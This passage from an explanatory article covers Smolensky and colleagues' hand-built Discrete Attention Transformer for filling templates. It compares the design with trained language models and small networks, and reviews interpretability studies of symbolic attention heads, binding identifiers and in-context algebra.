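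In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen worked in the opposite direction, training transformers under constraints that let them translate the finished weights into Python programs, which they called Transformer Programs. Smolensky and colleagues describe the DAT as essentially the version of this design in which variables hold categories rather than numbers. The two differ in that each attention head in a Transformer Program reads only one variable each for its query, key and value, and uses the nearest matching position, or the first position in the sequence if none matches.

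Friedman and colleagues trained their networks, so their result bears on learnability in a way that the DAT's cannot. The networks learned simpler tasks but had difficulty with long inputs and with finding compact programs. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, also extract programs from a trained discrete transformer. They consider superposition, the encoding of several features in overlapping directions, the main obstacle to doing this with ordinary transformers. The DAT's one-hot blocks rule out superposition.

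### Departures from a standard transformer

The DAT is simpler than a standard transformer in some respects and more powerful in others. Smolensky and colleagues suggest adding features of each architecture to the other.

| Standard transformer | DAT | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blends values from many positions | It copies from one exact match or not at all | Reward attention to a single source during training |
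| Normalization rescales the whole vector | DATnorm leaves one value per variable | Reward the use of one value per variable |
| Layers usually have several attention heads | Each layer has one | Give the DAT more heads, so that productions that cannot conflict share a layer |
| Layers contain an MLP | There is none | Combine DAT-like parts with ordinary parts that have one |
| Each layer runs once per symbol | Some groups of layers repeat until nothing changes | Add repeating groups of layers |
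| Text generators attend only to current and earlier positions | One production looks ahead | None |
| The next position receives only the new symbol | It receives the full state | Pass on the full state |

The lack of an MLP and extra heads does not weaken the claim about what transformers can compute, since a standard transformer has both and could leave them unused. The repeated layers matter more, because a designer could replace them with a long stack of ordinary layers for prompts up to a fixed length, but longer prompts would need a longer stack. This task may not require passing on the full state, since each symbol occurs only once in the new question, and a network that received only J could look up J there and recover its field.

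Passing on the full state would also make training harder. During training, a standard transformer receives the correct text and processes all its positions in parallel. If each position depends on the finished state of the one before, the network has to process them in order. Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge that processing them in order would complicate or prevent the usual parallel training.

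Exact matching also hinders training, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change which position wins. For future work, Smolensky and colleagues suggest replacing it with a softmax sharp enough to put nearly all the weight on one position. A small bonus that shrinks from left to right would break ties in favor of the leftmost match, but it wouldn't handle the case after L, where no position should win. Friedman and colleagues' rule of falling back on the first position could handle that case.

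Some evidence suggests that more discrete attention can help, or at least do no harm. Csordás and colleagues found in 2021 that a similar constraint substantially improved how well transformers generalized to more deeply nested problems. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) reports a trained language model that combines Boolean attention with MLP-like layers whose units perform named logical operations. The model matches a conventional baseline on benchmarks, and researchers can trace a word it generates back to the named units that produced it. It learns its operations from data and does not use PSL, so it supports the general idea of discrete components more than the DAT's particular design.

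The most ambitious proposal is the Semi-formal Transformer, which would combine a DAT-like network with an ordinary transformer. Its residual stream has two parts. The formal part holds one symbolic value per variable, and only a special group of attention heads can write to it. A term in the training objective encourages these heads to attend to a single source, and DATnorm cleans up what they write. The other part works as in an ordinary transformer, with its own heads and MLPs. Both groups of heads can read both parts, so ordinary neural processing could control which formal operation is used and when. Designers could also program the formal heads in advance with operations useful for a particular subject.

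Smolensky and colleagues call this design "rather heavy-handed and naive" and report no tests of it. They point instead to the Differentiable Tree Machine, by Soulos and colleagues, which divides the work in the same way, with a neural network choosing among exact operations on tree structures. Four of the DAT's designers, Opper, Fernandez, Smolensky and Gao, later proposed a form of attention in *TRA* (2025) intended to generalize better to inputs of different lengths.

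## What the construction shows about trained language models

The DAT fills templates perfectly because its designers gave it a program for doing so. To find out whether trained networks can also do the task, Smolensky and colleagues tested 12 existing language models and trained six small networks from scratch.

### Language models in 2024

Between 23 September and 6 October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues gave each language model 100 standard prompts, each containing one example, with a short instruction to complete the pattern and output only the answer. They reported no error margins, but the number of prompts is enough to calculate them.

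| Model | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 66–82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60% | 50–69% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 47–66% |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% each | 38–58% |
| o1-mini | 45% | 36–55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 29–48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23% | 16–32% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 12–27% |
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 12% each | 7–20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 2–11% |

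The order in the middle of the table is unreliable, since many of the intervals overlap. OpenAI's o1-preview scored too far below GPT-4 for the gap to be chance. Its low score is surprising because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and Smolensky and colleagues do not explain the result. The models in the table are now two years old, and no one appears to have published scores for newer models on this data set, so the results don't show what current models can do.

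Further tests of GPT-4 suggest what made the task hard. It scored 97% with two slots of one symbol each, 62% with three slots of mixed lengths and 23% with ten slots of mixed lengths. Slot length alone had little effect. GPT-4 scored 100% when every slot held three symbols and 89% when every slot held ten.

The 100% score is odd, because those prompts had one, two or four slots, like the standard prompts on which GPT-4 scored 75%. One possible reason is that all their slots had the same length, so a model could copy from the right place by counting symbols, without finding where each slot begins and ends. Consistent with this, GPT-4 normally scored 95% with five examples in the prompt, but only 71% when the slots held seven symbols in the examples and one, two or four in the new case.

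Accuracy also depended on the choice of symbols, rising to 88% when English words replaced the random two-letter strings and falling to 54% when the strings were in upper case. A procedure that dealt only with the pattern would score the same on all three kinds of symbols. Part of the difference may come from how language models divide text into tokens, since an unusual pair of letters can take two tokens where a common word takes one. Accuracy also rose with more examples, reaching 96% with four, although one example logically determines the answer.

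### Small networks trained on the task

The six small networks, three of them transformers, learned from about 280,000 prompts of the standard kind, with at most four slots and four symbols per slot. Smolensky and colleagues then tested them on the same four kinds of prompt as the DAT. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Network | Familiar kind | New symbols | Seven symbols per slot | Seven slots |
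|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only transformer | 99.97% | 0.7% | 69% | 22% |
| The same without MLPs | 99.9% | 0.7% | 71% | 33% |
| Encoder-decoder transformer | 86% | 0.5% | 63% | 18% |
| Mamba (a recurrent design) | 91% | 1.4% | 0% | 7% |

The two older types of network reached only 48% and 64% on familiar prompts and less than 1% on the rest. The transformer without MLPs did about as well as the one with them on familiar prompts and better with seven slots, which fits the DAT's attention-only design.

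The training data included the "new" symbols, which were upper-case strings, in "echo" prompts such as `Q ZW A ZW . Q VI A`, where the answer is `VI .`, so the networks had been trained to produce these symbols but had never seen them in a template with several symbols or slots. A network that had learned to copy whatever fills a slot would have answered correctly. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that what these networks learned was not abstract and depended strongly on the particular symbols in training.

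That is the natural conclusion about each network as a whole, but it may not apply to every part of the network. A network could identify the template correctly but fail to copy an unfamiliar symbol into it, and its answer would still be wrong. The echo prompts might also have taught the networks to give a one-symbol answer whenever they see an upper-case symbol. Researchers would have to examine the wrong answers or the networks' internal states to distinguish these possibilities.

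The DAT shows that suitable weights exist for a network of roughly this type, but training instead found weights that worked nearly perfectly on familiar prompts and failed on new symbols. GPT-4's 54% on upper-case strings suggests that broader training can reduce a model's dependence on particular symbols, though it remains far from eliminating it.

### Hypotheses for trained networks

Smolensky and colleagues turn the DAT into a list of predictions about the inside of any transformer that has learned the task:

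- For each production, some attention head in the trained network attends most to the positions that the production would select.
- Part of that head's input, query, key and value vectors matches the DAT's vectors for the same production, after a linear transformation. With 29 productions by their count and four vectors each, this gives 116 separate hypotheses.
- All symbols in the same slot share a component in some subspace (a limited set of directions) of the residual stream. All slots of the same type do too.

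They also state a general version for other tasks, in which researchers do not know the variables in advance and have to discover them.

A trained network is unlikely to match the program one production at a time. The decoder-only transformer in the table had six layers with one attention head each, so it had six attention operations for a task that takes the DAT about 30 productions, some repeated many times. It must either combine several productions in one operation or use a different method. Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge that trained transformers do the task with far fewer layers, and they expect their variables to account for only part of what such a network encodes.

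For the second hypothesis, they propose using DISCOVER, which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019. A researcher first guesses the structure that a hidden vector encodes, for instance that the vector at some position stands for the symbol L in field *y*. An auxiliary network then learns a vector for each variable and each value, along with a linear transformation. It is trained to bring the resulting tensor product representations as close as possible to the real hidden vectors, and a close fit supports the guess.

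The next step is to test whether the network uses this structure. The researcher subtracts the contribution of one value from the encoding, adds that of another and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Soulos and colleagues did this in 2020 with a recurrent network that translated commands into actions. When they replaced the contribution of "twice" with that of "thrice" in the encoding of `jump twice after run left`, the network produced the correct output for `jump thrice after run left`. After several such changes in a row, it produced the correct output for `walk thrice after look right`.

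The same test could be run on Swap. Suppose a trained model has just written `J K L`, and a researcher changes the field of L from *y* to *x*. In the template, V follows *y*, but *x* comes last. If the model works like the DAT, it should end its answer instead of writing V. No one appears to have published such a test on a transformer that does templatic generation, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

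### Labels that bind facts together

The earliest of this evidence predates the DAT. In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt studied how a trained language model handles prompts such as "K lives in WA. J lives in MD. Where does J live?" To answer, the model has to keep track of which person goes with which place. They found that it in effect gives each fact an identifier and adds that identifier to the vectors for both the person and the place. The identifiers occupy a separate subspace.

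This supports the hypothesis about shared components. The identifiers only partially match the DAT's region labels, though Smolensky and colleagues hold that the two correspond directly. Both show which items belong together, but a region label also shows what kind of part the items form, such as the question of the new case, and the program relies on this when it looks up the next field.

### Three stages of symbolic heads

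*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to finding NextField in trained models. In its main task, random tokens follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. For example, after `iac ilege iac` and `ptest yi ptest`, the correct continuation of `ks ixe` is `ks`. Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of such prompts right with two examples.

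They proposed that three groups of attention heads solve the task in sequence, and each group resembles a step in the PSL program.

| Heads | What they do | Nearest step in the program | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers | Label a token as A or B by comparing it with others in the same example | Giving a field to symbols that occur in both question and answer | The output keeps some information about the token itself |
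| Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers | Predict whether A or B comes next | NextField 1, which finds the next field in the example | They match mainly on the place within an example, while NextField matches on the preceding field |
| Retrieval heads, in late layers | Find the token that A or B now stands for | NextField 2, which finds the field's content in the new question | They can spread attention over several positions |

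Yang and colleagues tested the proposal by copying activity from one prompt into another. In a simplified version with one example per prompt, the first prompt might be `x y x`, `p q`, which follows the pattern ABA and continues with `p`. The second might be `y x x`, `q p`, which follows ABB and also continues with `p`. The token `p` is A in the first prompt and B in the second. If a head's output represents the token, copying it from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it represents the variable, the model should now continue the first prompt with that prompt's own B, `q`, which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the output of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads moved the model toward `q`.

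When Yang and colleagues removed the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In control runs, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get the same drop. A decoder trained to read the rule from the outputs of the first two groups of heads was still more than 98% accurate on entirely different tokens. This supports the hypothesis that some subspace encodes a variable in the same way whatever its value.

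A head's strength as a symbolic induction head was almost unrelated to its strength as an ordinary induction head (a correlation of 0.11). Trained models therefore seem to have separate mechanisms for continuing a string and for finding the next role in a pattern, just as the PSL program distinguishes ContField from NextField.

Yang and colleagues found all three groups of heads in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. These models solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in analogies between letter strings and between words.

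The task is much simpler than templatic generation, because each slot holds one token and the answer is one token long. Matching by position within an example works only under these conditions. When slots vary in length, the third symbol may belong to different slots in different examples, so a model needs something more like the DAT's field labels. It is still unknown whether trained models have such labels.

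### Algebra with changing symbols

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a small transformer, with four layers of eight attention heads each, on a task where no symbol has a fixed meaning. Its prompts listed facts about groups, such as `kc = f`. A group is a set with a rule for combining two members into a third, like the hours on a clock under addition. Sixteen symbols stood for the members, and their meanings changed from one prompt to the next, so the network had to work out each symbol's role from the facts it was given.

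Given enough facts, the network was almost always right, even when the prompt contained neither the fact it had to complete nor its reversed form (`ck` for `kc`). It did equally well on eight-member groups it had not seen in training. To find out how, Todd and colleagues built prompts that each allowed only one strategy. With 50 facts in the prompt, the network scored 97% or more on four strategies: copying a fact, copying its reversed form, recognizing the member that leaves others unchanged, and eliminating impossible answers. It scored only 60% when it had to chain several facts.

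Todd and colleagues traced copying to a single attention head. They took the head's output on a prompt that contained the needed fact and inserted it while the model processed a prompt that lacked the fact. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The head also copied from reversed facts, with an effect of 0.48.

This is good evidence for the first hypothesis, that a head's attention can follow the pattern of a production. The head tests two symbols together and copies the answer that goes with them, much as ContField tests several variables and copies a symbol. When the prompt contains no suitable fact, the head often attends to its own position and promotes no symbol strongly. The head has learned to approximate the DAT's built-in ability to copy nothing when nothing matches.

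The head is less strict than a production, though. If the prompt contains both `kc = f` and `kc = j`, the head promotes both answers, whereas a production would choose only the leftmost. It also accepts a reversed fact when the exact one is missing, which would require a second production in PSL. The result doesn't show that training can overcome the failure on new symbols, because training and testing used the same 16 symbols and changed only their meanings.

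### Generative linguistics

Smolensky has applied the construction to a dispute in his own field. Generative linguists explain syntax with systems of symbolic rules, but language models produce fluent sentences without being given such rules. In *Whatmough Lecture XVIII*, at Harvard, Smolensky (2025) asked whether this success refutes the basic principles of generative linguistics, and answered with a "rather nuanced" no.

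He considered four principles. The first is that generating language with human-level syntax requires symbolic grammatical rules. The others are that linguistic explanation needs built-in symbolic structure, that children need innate knowledge of grammatical rule systems, and that features common to all languages come from innate limits on what people can learn. He planned to spend most of the lecture on the first, starting from the work on PSL and the DAT.

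The construction helps defend the first principle. Someone who cites language models against that principle has to assume that a network of numbers does not use symbolic rules, and the DAT is a counterexample. But this doesn't establish the principle, which says that rules are *necessary*, because one network that works by rules doesn't show that every successful network must. The construction also has little bearing on the two principles about innateness, which concern learning, because the DAT learns nothing.

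Smolensky and colleagues accept that linguistics may have been wrong for centuries to adopt symbolic frameworks, but they think it is also possible that transformers naturally implement symbolic computation. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) draws on interpretability research to reach a compatible view, that language models encode much of their grammatical knowledge in a nearly discrete form and move between discrete and graded processing as needed.

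### Two objections

A hand-built network may reveal little about trained ones, because many different programs can fill a template and the DAT has features that ordinary transformers lack. Smolensky and colleagues argue that the DAT's calculations would also work with distributed encodings like those in trained networks, so it is "entirely possible" that a trained transformer computes in much the same way. This only establishes a possibility, and the small networks' failure on new symbols shows that training can produce networks that compute differently.

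Constructions of this kind have led to useful tests before. In 2022 Akyürek and colleagues proved by construction that transformers could carry out three standard methods of linear regression. They then trained transformers on regression problems and compared them with the constructed versions. The trained networks' behavior shifted from one method to another depending on the number of layers and the noise in the data. Because of the construction, the researchers knew which methods to look for. The DAT can help researchers look for templates in the same way, but someone still has to compare it with trained models.

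The other objection comes from the classical side. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could implement symbol systems. They could say that the DAT is such an implementation, and that the PSL program is the whole explanation and the network only the hardware. This is largely right for the DAT itself, since the program predicts every answer.

Smolensky and colleagues argue that if trained models turn out to use mechanisms for processing symbols, symbolic theory will have gained a way for symbolic processing to arise by learning from data, which it never had on its own. Yang and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as support for the old claim that abstract thought needs some form of symbol processing and as evidence against the claim that the machinery for it has to be innate.

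Whether a trained model "merely" implements a symbolic program also depends on how precisely it implements it. Yang and colleagues found traces of particular tokens in heads that mainly represent variables, and they leave open whether language models carry out symbolic processes precisely or only approximate them. GPT-4's scores suggest approximation, because they depended heavily on the choice of symbols. A program that treats all symbols alike would not produce that dependence, so an account of the errors has to include the network as well as the program.
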